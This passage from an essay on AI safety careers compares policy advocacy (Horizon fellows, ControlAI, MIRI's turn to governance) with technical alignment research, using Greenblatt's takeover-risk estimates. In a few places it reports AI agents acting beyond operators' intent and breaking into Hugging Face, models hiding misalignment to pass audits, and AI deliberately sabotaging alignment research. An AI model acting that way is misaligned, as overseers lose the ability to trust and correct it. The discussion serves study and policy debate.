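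Academics and former officials can also meet when governments won't, through Track 2 dialogues in which they don't speak for their governments. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of such talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and they continued through the official freeze. The participants have published three reports on terminology, which matters because negotiators who use the same word for different things can sign an agreement that each side later thinks the other has broken. It is hard to say what the talks changed. The 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons covered the sort of subject they discuss, but officials in both countries had their own reasons to want it.

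Nobody has published a count of the people who work on AI agreements between the United States and China. Four people wrote MIRI's draft agreement, and its first author, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote one of the main surveys of verification methods, which suggests the field is small. Leaders who attended the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 named US-China relations among the areas most in need of resources. Official posts are even scarcer. Perhaps a few dozen people on each side ever take part in a negotiation, and most of them will have spent ten years or more on other subjects first. A newcomer who wants to influence a deal by 2029 has a better chance through verification research or a think tank than by joining the foreign service.

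## Fellows in government and campaigns aimed at lawmakers

Treaties, state laws and testing institutes all depend on officials who understand AI and politicians who want to act. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, pays specialists to work in government offices and think tanks. ControlAI, a campaign group based mainly in London, asks legislators, one at a time, to support binding rules on the most powerful AI and, more recently, a ban on superintelligence.

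### Horizon's fellows

Horizon recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies, and it doesn't require policy experience. According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, fellows take ten weeks of part-time remote training and then work full time in Washington for one or two years. Their hosts have included the White House, the Commerce Department, Senate committees and the offices of House members. Horizon pays them between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, so a congressional office with a tight budget gets an expert for free.

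*Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, counts more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 150 under "Fellows Placed", but that figure comes from Horizon's review of 2025 and includes everyone whom any of Horizon's programmes helped into technology policy.

Fellowships of this kind seem to affect fellows' careers. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, a Harvard study of more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes, compared fellows with similarly motivated finalists. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and a significant gap remained up to eight years after they started. If Horizon had the same effect, about 24 of its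 first 80 fellows would be in government because of the programme.

The effect on policy is much harder to establish. A fellow may draft part of a bill, but colleagues rewrite it and a senator decides whether to introduce it. Without the fellow, the office might have hired someone just as good. The host also assigns the work, so a fellow who cares about loss of control over AI may spend a year on broadband policy. Horizon's approach makes the most sense if officials already want to reduce the risks of AI and mainly lack knowledge.

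In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the salaries of Horizon fellows in offices that worked on AI policy. Critics said this gave one billionaire's network too much influence in Washington and shifted attention from existing harms to speculative catastrophes. They also pointed to the network's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from licensing rules that smaller competitors could not meet. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies.

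That reply addresses the charge that Horizon gives its fellows instructions, but a programme can also influence policy by choosing whom to train. If most of its recruits worry about catastrophic risk, the offices that host them will hear more about it. Offices can reduce the problem by telling the public who pays their staff and by taking advice from people without ties to the funder.

### ControlAI's briefings

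ControlAI's staff write to lawmakers they have never met, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage the signatories to speak out and propose legislation. The British statement, quoted in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

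| | Staff briefing lawmakers | Reach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | about 3 | 125 signatories in 16 months, to May 2026 | two debates in the Lords, an amendment, a bill |
| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers in about nine months | parliamentary hearings on superintelligence |
| US | about 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months | no comparable result by May 2026 |

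These numbers come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, which compares the British campaign with eight others. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge, which signed up 87 MPs in a year for a referendum on EU membership. It gained signatories about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a motion and helped win the Climate Change Act in three and a half years, whereas ControlAI has not yet won a law.

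Both assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. ControlAI also commented on their draft. The signatures are easy to check, but the assessors had more freedom in choosing the other campaigns and judging how much each asked of politicians.

About half the British politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That is a good rate, but politicians who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, and some might have reached the same view anyway. Lord Fairfax opened one of the Lords debates with a question that cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). ControlAI's part in the other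 debate is clearer, because the opening speaker thanked the group for its support (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026)).

The legislation is also easier to trace to ControlAI. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

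More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, so MPs apparently did not debate the bill on the 13th. Lake, who was due to lead the debate on the 19th, is one of ControlAI's signatories.

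Only about 46 of the 125 signatories sit in the Commons, where a majority takes more than 320 votes. ControlAI has focused on backbenchers, and the industry on ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI.

In Canada, briefings by one ControlAI employee led to hearings at which the organization's staff testified alongside outside experts. Canada can do little about American models by itself, so the hearings matter mainly as a step towards the coalition of countries described in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026). ControlAI wants those countries to prohibit superintelligence and enforce the ban with inspections and sanctions.

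The American results are the hardest to attribute. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. That is close to what ControlAI wants, but Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley and could have learned about the issue from many other people.

### Segerie's case for advocacy

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) argues that many more people should do work like ControlAI's. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risks, and advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

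The argument starts from measures that companies and governments know about but don't use. In SaferAI's ratings of risk management, the best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found at its rivals would score 59%. Segerie thinks companies won't close that gap under competitive pressure, so governments have to force them. He thinks governments don't do this because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

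He sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: knows that serious people think there is a big problem
- Level 1: is convinced that AI threatens human existence
- Level 2: actively pushes for safety
- Level 3: pushes for it even alone or at some cost

Segerie guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. In the US Congress, 40 members (about 7%) have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI). He places those discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts about three members at Level 3.

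He also says the number of members has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023, when it was "a handful". But growth from five members to 40 is only three doublings, or about one every 13 months over that period. Interest in Congress is clearly rising, though perhaps more slowly than he suggests.

Segerie blames the field itself for much of the ignorance. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that struggled to find funding, estimated that American AI governance has 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers, which would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy. The leaders who met at the February 2026 summit also wanted more resources for advocacy.

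The industry has far more access to officials. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. But EU negotiators still agreed on the AI Act that December, including its rules for general-purpose models, so counting meetings is a poor way to predict the outcome.

Segerie thinks policymakers need to hear the same message from several independent people. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, moved opinions by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that one meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and asks funders to stop rejecting advocacy groups on the grounds that another group does similar work.

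If he is right, it is puzzling that half of ControlAI's new contacts sign after a meeting. Many probably agreed already or found the statement easy to support. They may do little when supporting it requires sacrifice, and the willingness to act even then distinguishes Level 3 from the other levels.

### The case for more research

Segerie's argument depends on good measures being ready, and a few of the cases so far suggest that politicians' willingness to act isn't enough. The people behind the 2022 chip limits and California's definition of an incident wanted to act, but more enthusiasm would not have fixed either text. SaferAI's 59% is further evidence, because even a company that copied all the best existing practices would fall well short.

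Two other cases support Segerie's view. Legislators removed an audit requirement from the draft of SB 53, and Anthropic wrote a promise to pause and then dropped it. Researchers could have improved both texts without preventing either removal.

Experts warned 80,000 Hours that much governance research may prove useless, which is a fair criticism of long reports written for no particular reader. But advocates also find it hard to show what they achieved. ControlAI, for example, can't show which signatories it persuaded. The best example of useful research is still CSET's early work on chip exports.

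Each camp looks for different evidence. Segerie would judge governance work by "minds moved", so he won't care about a good draft that no minister has read. He wants better ways to track how many policymakers have reached each level, and he wants advocates to publish predictions so that they get credit when they are right. Researchers would point to a rule that officials adopted because somebody had already worked out the details, and that then worked as intended. They won't be impressed by the number of politicians persuaded if the resulting law is full of gaps.

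Comparing countries would be a more useful test for both. If Britain and Canada pass strong laws while similar countries without such campaigns don't, advocacy will deserve much of the credit. If willing legislatures keep passing rules that don't achieve their aims, the next recruit should probably be a researcher. Neither has happened often enough yet to draw a conclusion.

Some research also helps advocates directly. A policy advocate who commented on Segerie's essay described a trial by Social Change Lab, which tested how 11 possible AI harms affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. ControlAI leads with extinction when it talks to lawmakers. They may react differently from the public, and it would be worth finding out whether they do.

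### How this work can do harm

80,000 Hours warns that people in government can politicise AI safety by tying it to one ideological camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. That hasn't happened in Congress so far, at least by Segerie's count of the members who have discussed AGI or loss of control, which includes 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. ControlAI's supporters also come from several parties. But the super PACs that fought over AI in the 2026 elections could divide the parties, and so could a campaign popular with only one of them. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan, which is a reason for advocates to worry less about causing a partisan divide but doesn't justify deepening it.

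Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but, in Segerie's summary, fears that hasty action will entrench the wrong approach. He considers the American government too incompetent and self-serving to trust with heavy regulation.

Segerie traces the disagreement mainly to how likely each of them thinks a catastrophe is. As an invented example, suppose a rule would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but do lasting damage equivalent to one percentage point of risk. If the risk is 50%, the rule removes five points and is well worth having, but if the risk is 2%, it removes only 0.2 points and does more harm than good. Someone who believes the higher figure still has reason to take Ball's warning seriously, because a bad rule that blocks a better one also does more harm when the danger is greater.

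According to Segerie, the AI researcher Richard Ngo worries instead that people who hear that AI will be enormously powerful, but get no concrete proposal, may decide to build it first. Ngo gives the founding of OpenAI as an example. Segerie answers that advocates now have plenty to ask for, such as enforcement of the EU's code of practice.

ControlAI took some of this risk on purpose. It explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it raised awareness first and argued for a prohibition once lawmakers understood the problem better. Its first statement asked for binding regulation, but that could mean almost anything from an annual report to a licence. The 2026 bill is much more specific and much easier to reject.

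Staff inside government are more likely to do harm by giving false reassurance. 80,000 Hours warns against suggesting that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is. A fellow who helps pass a weak disclosure law may leave legislators thinking they have dealt with AI and can move on. That could easily happen with a law like California's, because on paper it covered incident reports.

Advocates can mislead by leaving things out. Segerie describes about ten organisations that privately worried about catastrophic risk but named no risks in a joint submission to an international consultation, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign, though it had earlier removed the page on risks from its own website, a removal Segerie now considers a mistake. Being vague can get an advocate a second meeting, but officials may conclude that the experts aren't very worried.

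### Whether an incident could replace advocacy

Aviation and nuclear power got much of their safety regulation after accidents, so perhaps AI's dangers will persuade lawmakers without advocates' help. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed governments in 2026, partly tested this idea. Segerie concedes that Mythos, and the White House's talks with Anthropic about it, may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than all civil society groups combined.

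The effect was narrow, though. Mythos helped Segerie talk about hacking with ministers' advisers, but the conversations did not move on to other risks, and some advisers asked whether Mythos was just hype. In the US, it led to an executive order that, by his account, almost failed and did not address biological weapons or loss of control. In Europe, he saw a push for technological independence from the US, with safety a lower priority than before.

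Segerie borrows an explanation from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development: an event changes people's minds only if they already believe that such an event would mean danger, recognise it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. Officials already knew what a cyberattack was and whom to call about it, but few had a similar understanding of a model that resists its developers.

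The incidents of summer 2026 were closer to loss of control, and they changed the agenda. On 7 September, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Sobel introduced his bill the next day, and Lake later cited similar incidents in calling for binding rules. In October, however, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

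California moved further after the same attack on Hugging Face. Newsom could revive parts of a bill that legislators had already debated and passed, and its author was still in the state senate. Sobel also had a text ready, but his government had never accepted the idea behind it. An incident seems to help most when someone with power has already partly agreed to a specific measure, and advocates work to secure that partial agreement.

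Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, goes further and argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Even someone who doubts the case for a ban has reason not to wait, because the next incident may do far more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Conditions of the work

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Green card holders can apply to Horizon and for some congressional posts, though those jobs are harder for them to get, and many think tanks also hire foreigners without green cards. Jobs that need a security clearance can take months to start, and current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that allow it, generally rules a candidate out.

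Party ties matter almost as much. 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can effectively lock someone into one party for many jobs. Congressional staff nearly always choose a party, and *The US AI policy landscape* says they rarely switch. Staff of the majority party usually have more influence, so Democratic offices will be the better places to work from January, at least until the next election. Career civil servants keep their jobs when administrations change, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post because reaching an influential one takes so long.

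Jobs in Congress are easier to get but less secure. A good intern can reach an influential policy post in two or three years, often without an advanced degree. But staffers commonly work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, entry-level pay is poor, and staffers can lose their jobs when their member loses an election. White House appointments last at most until the end of an administration and often end much sooner. Horizon's salary solves the problem of low pay for a year or two, but fellows still face the long hours.

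80,000 Hours lists burnout as a separate risk, partly because colleagues and bosses change so often that staff must keep rebuilding relationships. High turnover also weakens the case for placing people in government, since a fellow who spends a year earning a committee's trust loses much of the benefit if the chair retires. People who dislike networking and status will probably do better in research or technical governance.

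Campaigning suits people who can repeat the same argument many times without getting bored or exaggerating it. It may also be a better choice for those who can't work in Washington, since one employee in Canada was enough to get Parliament to hold hearings.

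## Why MIRI left technical research for policy, and who disagrees

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked for about twenty years on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. It now mostly tries to persuade governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. MIRI switched because it had stopped believing alignment research would succeed in time, whereas 80,000 Hours moved governance up its list largely because of the job market.

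Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it started an engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

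On 4 January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

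MIRI turned to policy after becoming less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low level, because officials and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. At a Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

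The decision therefore depended on comparing two small chances, and a modest change in either could reverse it. MIRI's failure is good evidence about the approaches it tried, but weaker evidence about everyone else's. One commenter on the announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and compared them to the physicists who searched for the ether for decades before Einstein. Although those physicists had no deadline, their history shows that a stuck field can suddenly advance.

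Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart, who later co-wrote one of the surveys of ways to verify AI agreements, also disagreed. She argued in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards, and over the next one to three years she expected more from influencing decision-makers in AI companies than from regulation. Since then, California, New York and the EU have regulated frontier developers, but no government has adopted anything close to a halt.

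Another commenter worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment appeared to progress. Someone replied that MIRI should state its premise, that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, because it was true, and added that without it they would be much less keen on government intervention. This last point is probably the most important in the exchange, because someone who thinks researchers have a fair chance of solving alignment in time has much less reason to follow MIRI into policy.

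By May 2024, the objective of MIRI's communications strategy was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. That December, a MIRI staff member commented on a post by Roko that MIRI had a new Technical Governance Team and was doing much less alignment research than before. The team released its draft treaty a year later.

### Greenblatt's plans

MIRI's announcement gave no probabilities for either kind of success, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, has given some for a similar comparison. He sorts possible futures into lettered plans by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. In Plan D, roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow development. *The current bottleneck is political will,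 not research* reports that he first put takeover risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

These numbers are Greenblatt's own judgments, not calculations, of how likely a takeover would be if the world followed each plan. He co-wrote *AI 2040*, the scenario that recommends Plan A, and its supplement comparing the plans contains similar guesses by his colleagues. Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement, says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates (summarised in Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The individual authors' estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30% under Plan A, and from 45% (Greenblatt, the most optimistic) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D.

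| Plan | What happens | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Takeover risk (Greenblatt) | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 28% | 19% | 3–15% |
| C+ | US regulation slows development by at least two months | 55% | – | 8–25% |
| C | the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | about 20% | 10–20% |
| D | companies race, spending at least 1% of resources on safety | 75% | 45% | 25–50% |

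(Plan B, which the table omits, is to sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra lead on safety.)

Most of the expected benefit of Plan A comes from extra time. Lifland supposes that about six years would pass between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over, compared with about one year under Plan D. Safety researchers would put in a million person-years of work instead of 200. He expects this to reduce takeover risk only from 75% to 28%, so he must think additional research has sharply diminishing returns, or that some of the danger has little to do with the amount of research.

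Segerie notes that Greenblatt's original reduction, from 45% to 7%, would need a near-ideal Plan A. On that reading, the 12 points between 7% and 19% reflect governments reaching an agreement but running it less well than they could, so the revision does not show a loss of faith in agreements.

Greenblatt's estimate of about 20% risk under Plan C is a bigger problem for people who use his numbers to argue for a treaty. If one careful company could reduce the risk to 20% by using its lead to work on safety, an agreement with China would lower it by only one more percentage point. The two estimates may assume slightly different versions of the plans, and Greenblatt's co-authors mostly disagree with him; Larsen and Kokotajlo put takeover risk under Plan C at roughly 70%. But someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures has a better reason to work on what companies do with a lead than to become a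 treaty negotiator.

### The break-even point

Suppose for simplicity that only Plans A and D are possible, and that q is the chance of Plan A. Then:

overall risk = q × (risk under A) + (1 − q) × (risk under D)

Raising q by one percentage point shifts that much probability from Plan D to the safer Plan A, so it cuts overall takeover risk by a hundredth of the gap between their risks. With Greenblatt's revised figures, the gap is 45 − 19 = 26 points, so the cut is 0.26 points. A technical advance that lowers takeover risk by 0.26 points under both plans reduces overall risk by the same amount. An advance that helps only under Plan D has to lower risk there by slightly more, because Plan D might not happen. If Plan A has a 5% chance, the advance would have to cut Plan D risk by 0.27 points.

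| Assumptions | Risk under D | Risk under A | Technical cut worth one more point of Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's first figures | 45% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Greenblatt's revised figures | 45% | 19% | 0.26 |
| Lifland's figures | 75% | 28% | 0.47 |
| Revised, but half of agreements collapse | 45% | 32% | 0.13 |
| The same, and a collapse leaves risk at 55% | 45% | 37% | 0.08 |

The last two rows use invented chances of collapse. The worst case matters because chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if a deal broke down, companies could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had before. *AI 2040* therefore proposes building new data centres so that governments can destroy them if that happens. If a failed agreement left takeover risk at 55%, an agreement with more than a 72% chance of failing would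 be worse than none.

Even without discounting, technical research looks better than one might expect. An advance that lowered Plan D risk from 45% to 42.4% would do as much good as raising the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points, and the authors put the total chance of Plan A at 3% to 15%, or 5% to 20% in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. The advance would cut takeover risk under Plan D by about a seventeenth, which seems achievable for a field of 600 people. MIRI would answer that it isn't, because most of the field works on problems that have little to do with the main difficulty.

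The low odds of adoption hardly affect the value of raising them by one percentage point, but they may be evidence of how hard that is to do. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan pointed out that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader thought that if voters became angry enough about AI, a president might take over the companies. More advocates could lead to a takeover as easily as to a treaty. But a 5% chance that depends on the views of a few hundred officials may be easier to raise than the quality of everyone's alignment methods.

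Governance work can also aim for outcomes short of Plan A, a treaty. By Lifland's figures, moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan C+, domestic regulation, reduces risk by 0.20 points, compared with 0.47 for moving it to Plan A. Someone who could raise the chance of domestic regulation at least two and a half times as much as the chance of a treaty would therefore reduce risk more by working on regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Hamamoto, he suggested cutting the share of computing power that leading companies use for AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

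### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Governance and research can each change the value of the other, which the break-even comparison for the next recruit leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find a method that works even in a hurry, and it lowers risk from 45% to 35% under Plan D and from 19% to 15% under Plan A. The gap between the plans shrinks from 26 points to 20, so an agreement becomes less valuable and the two kinds of work are partly substitutes. If the method instead takes years to apply, it might lower risk only to 44% under Plan D but to 9% under Plan A. The gap then grows to 35 points, and research makes an agreement more valuable.

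MIRI sees technical research and policy mainly as complements. It said research would probably not have time to succeed unless policy gave it more. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They want humanity to first find ways to make people smarter, which would require a very long pause in AI development.

*AI 2040* disagrees about how to use the time. It has some sympathy for Plan S, an indefinite halt much like the one MIRI wants, but expects it to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have made less progress by then, because they would have had only older models to study. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five well-used years could reduce takeover risk far more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability. One way to use them well is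 to accept "safety taxes", which are extra costs that make a system safer. For example, governments could agree to ban models that reason in internal code people can't read, and let developers use more computing power to reach the same ability with models that reason in readable language.

In that example, technical researchers must identify the dangerous design, inspectors must check that nobody uses it, and negotiators must get both governments to accept the cost.

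### The case for technical research

A law can require companies to use a safeguard only if somebody has invented one that works. Recent research gives reason to doubt that today's main safeguard, alignment training, does. Developers train a model to behave well on a range of examples and hope the good behaviour will carry over (or "generalise") to new situations. Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training "often generalizes poorly". The company's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

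*Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, shows why regulators need technical research before they can write sensible rules. When researchers trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour, the models did better on that test but no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. A regulator who had required companies to pass the first test would have encouraged the method that didn't generalise.

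Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. This weakens any rule that relies on monitors reading a model's reasoning, and is one reason the team now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. So some technical researchers have responded to short deadlines by changing what they research rather than leaving for policy.

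Better methods can also make an agreement easier to accept. A government has more reason to refuse a safeguard that would cut its AI companies' output by 30% than one that would cut it by 3%. Segerie argues for advocacy, but he also wants engineers to build a shared library of safety techniques that Chinese companies or France's Mistral could adopt easily. On verification, Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's estimate that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, so cost would be a poor excuse for refusing.

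Technical work also requires permission from fewer people. A small team at one company can build a monitor this year without waiting for Congress or the Chinese government to act. Greenblatt's Plan D assumes such teams exist, and they may be the main reason his estimate for it is as low as 45%. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has also made Segerie's case. He thinks researchers now know perhaps 40 fairly easy measures that would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

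Even if companies adopted all 40, the measures might fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, which is why researchers increasingly combine several. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous actions for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only 0.8%, but if they share a weakness, all three could miss the full 20%. A law requiring three safeguards would look equally strict in both cases.

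How hopeful to be about alignment research depends on whether researchers can see their mistakes in time. Anthropic has proposed auditing a model repeatedly during development, rewinding its training when an audit finds signs of misalignment, and trying again. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* breaks alignment into distinct parts that he can imagine people solving, though he once found it hard to picture any solution. Kokotajlo objects that a capable model may realise it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. Repeated audits would then select for models that are good at passing audits. He thinks a few months of trial and error would be far too short, and that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers working alone.

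### Sceptics of both

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence that escapes control. They would put most effort into resilience, making society better able to withstand accidents and misuse regardless of which model causes them. For example, email filters and software patches stop many attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, partly because a single failure there could then do more damage.

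If they are right, Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk are far too high for every plan. If the risk were, for illustration, 2% under Plan D and 1% under Plan A, raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point would reduce takeover risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Neither treaty work nor most alignment research would then be a good use of a career, though incident reporting and technical expertise in government would still be useful. The break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides a little, since better security might have stopped the agents, but nobody had asked them to attack.

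Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work, makes a different objection in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It argues that competition and economic incentives decide which technologies people build, that a country or company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, and that institutions can at most change the details. Mechanize would profit from full automation, which is a reason to treat its argument with caution, but Segerie also lists incentives among the real obstacles to regulation.

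The argument is stronger about where technology is heading than about when it will get there. Plan A aims only to delay superintelligence, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its authors agree people can't stave it off for good. MIRI's strategy needs a much longer delay, so the objection threatens it more. The objection also threatens research that makes models safer but less competitive. If companies adopt only safeguards that don't hurt their competitiveness, a solution to alignment that does will go unused unless governments require it, and Mechanize thinks governments can't do that for long.

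### When AI does the research

AI systems already do a growing share of research, which raises the question of what people should work on. Segerie argues that AI will speed up technical research, and even some policy analysis, much more than consensus-building, because that requires persuading people.

Suppose a new safety requirement takes a year of research and a year of negotiation. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the process takes a little over 13 months, and negotiation accounts for 91% of it. Another good negotiator could then save months, compared with only a few weeks for another researcher.

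Kokotajlo partly agrees. He imagines AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed while social change depends on people who think at normal speed. He expects the pace of social change to fall somewhere in between, since people would constantly consult AI assistants. Assistants could already translate proposals, check drafts for loopholes and suggest compromises. But a senator has to cast the vote and voters have to accept the result, so some delay would remain however good the advice became.

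Some technical people are still needed in research, because somebody has to find out whether the automated researchers are trustworthy. An AI that wanted to avoid control could deliberately do alignment research badly. One of Anthropic's 2026 projects tests training methods against this kind of sabotage, in which no single piece of work is obviously bad. People who can check AI-produced alignment research may become more valuable as the amount of it grows. Research that an AI could repeat cheaply a year later is the most likely to lose value.

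### How much personal fit matters

A ranking of careers compares average workers, so a person's own strengths can change which career is better for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an average policy worker adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of Plan A over a career, while an average researcher cuts takeover risk by 0.0002 points. With Greenblatt's revised figures, the policy worker cuts takeover risk by 0.00026 points, 1.3 times as much as the researcher. Someone who would be 40% better than the average researcher but only average at policy would therefore cut risk more by choosing research.

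If we use his original 7% for Plan A, a policy worker is worth 1.9 researchers. If half of agreements collapse and risk returns to 45%, a policy worker is worth 0.65 researchers. In all three cases, a person with twice as much relative aptitude for one field should choose that field. Differences that large seem common. A good programmer who dreads meetings, or a gifted negotiator who struggles with statistics, could easily be several times better at one job than the other.

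A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's announcement wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach, which may need quite different skills. MIRI's Technical Governance Team partly addressed this concern, because its staff could use their technical training on questions such as how to verify a halt.

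Kokotajlo divides the work similarly in his advice to listeners. He wants people who understand hardware to work on verification, for example on equipment that lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. He wants policy people to work on limits to research computing, chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and expertise inside government. An engineer who accepts MIRI's argument can therefore act on it without becoming a lobbyist, and can find out whether the work suits them by spending a few months on such equipment.
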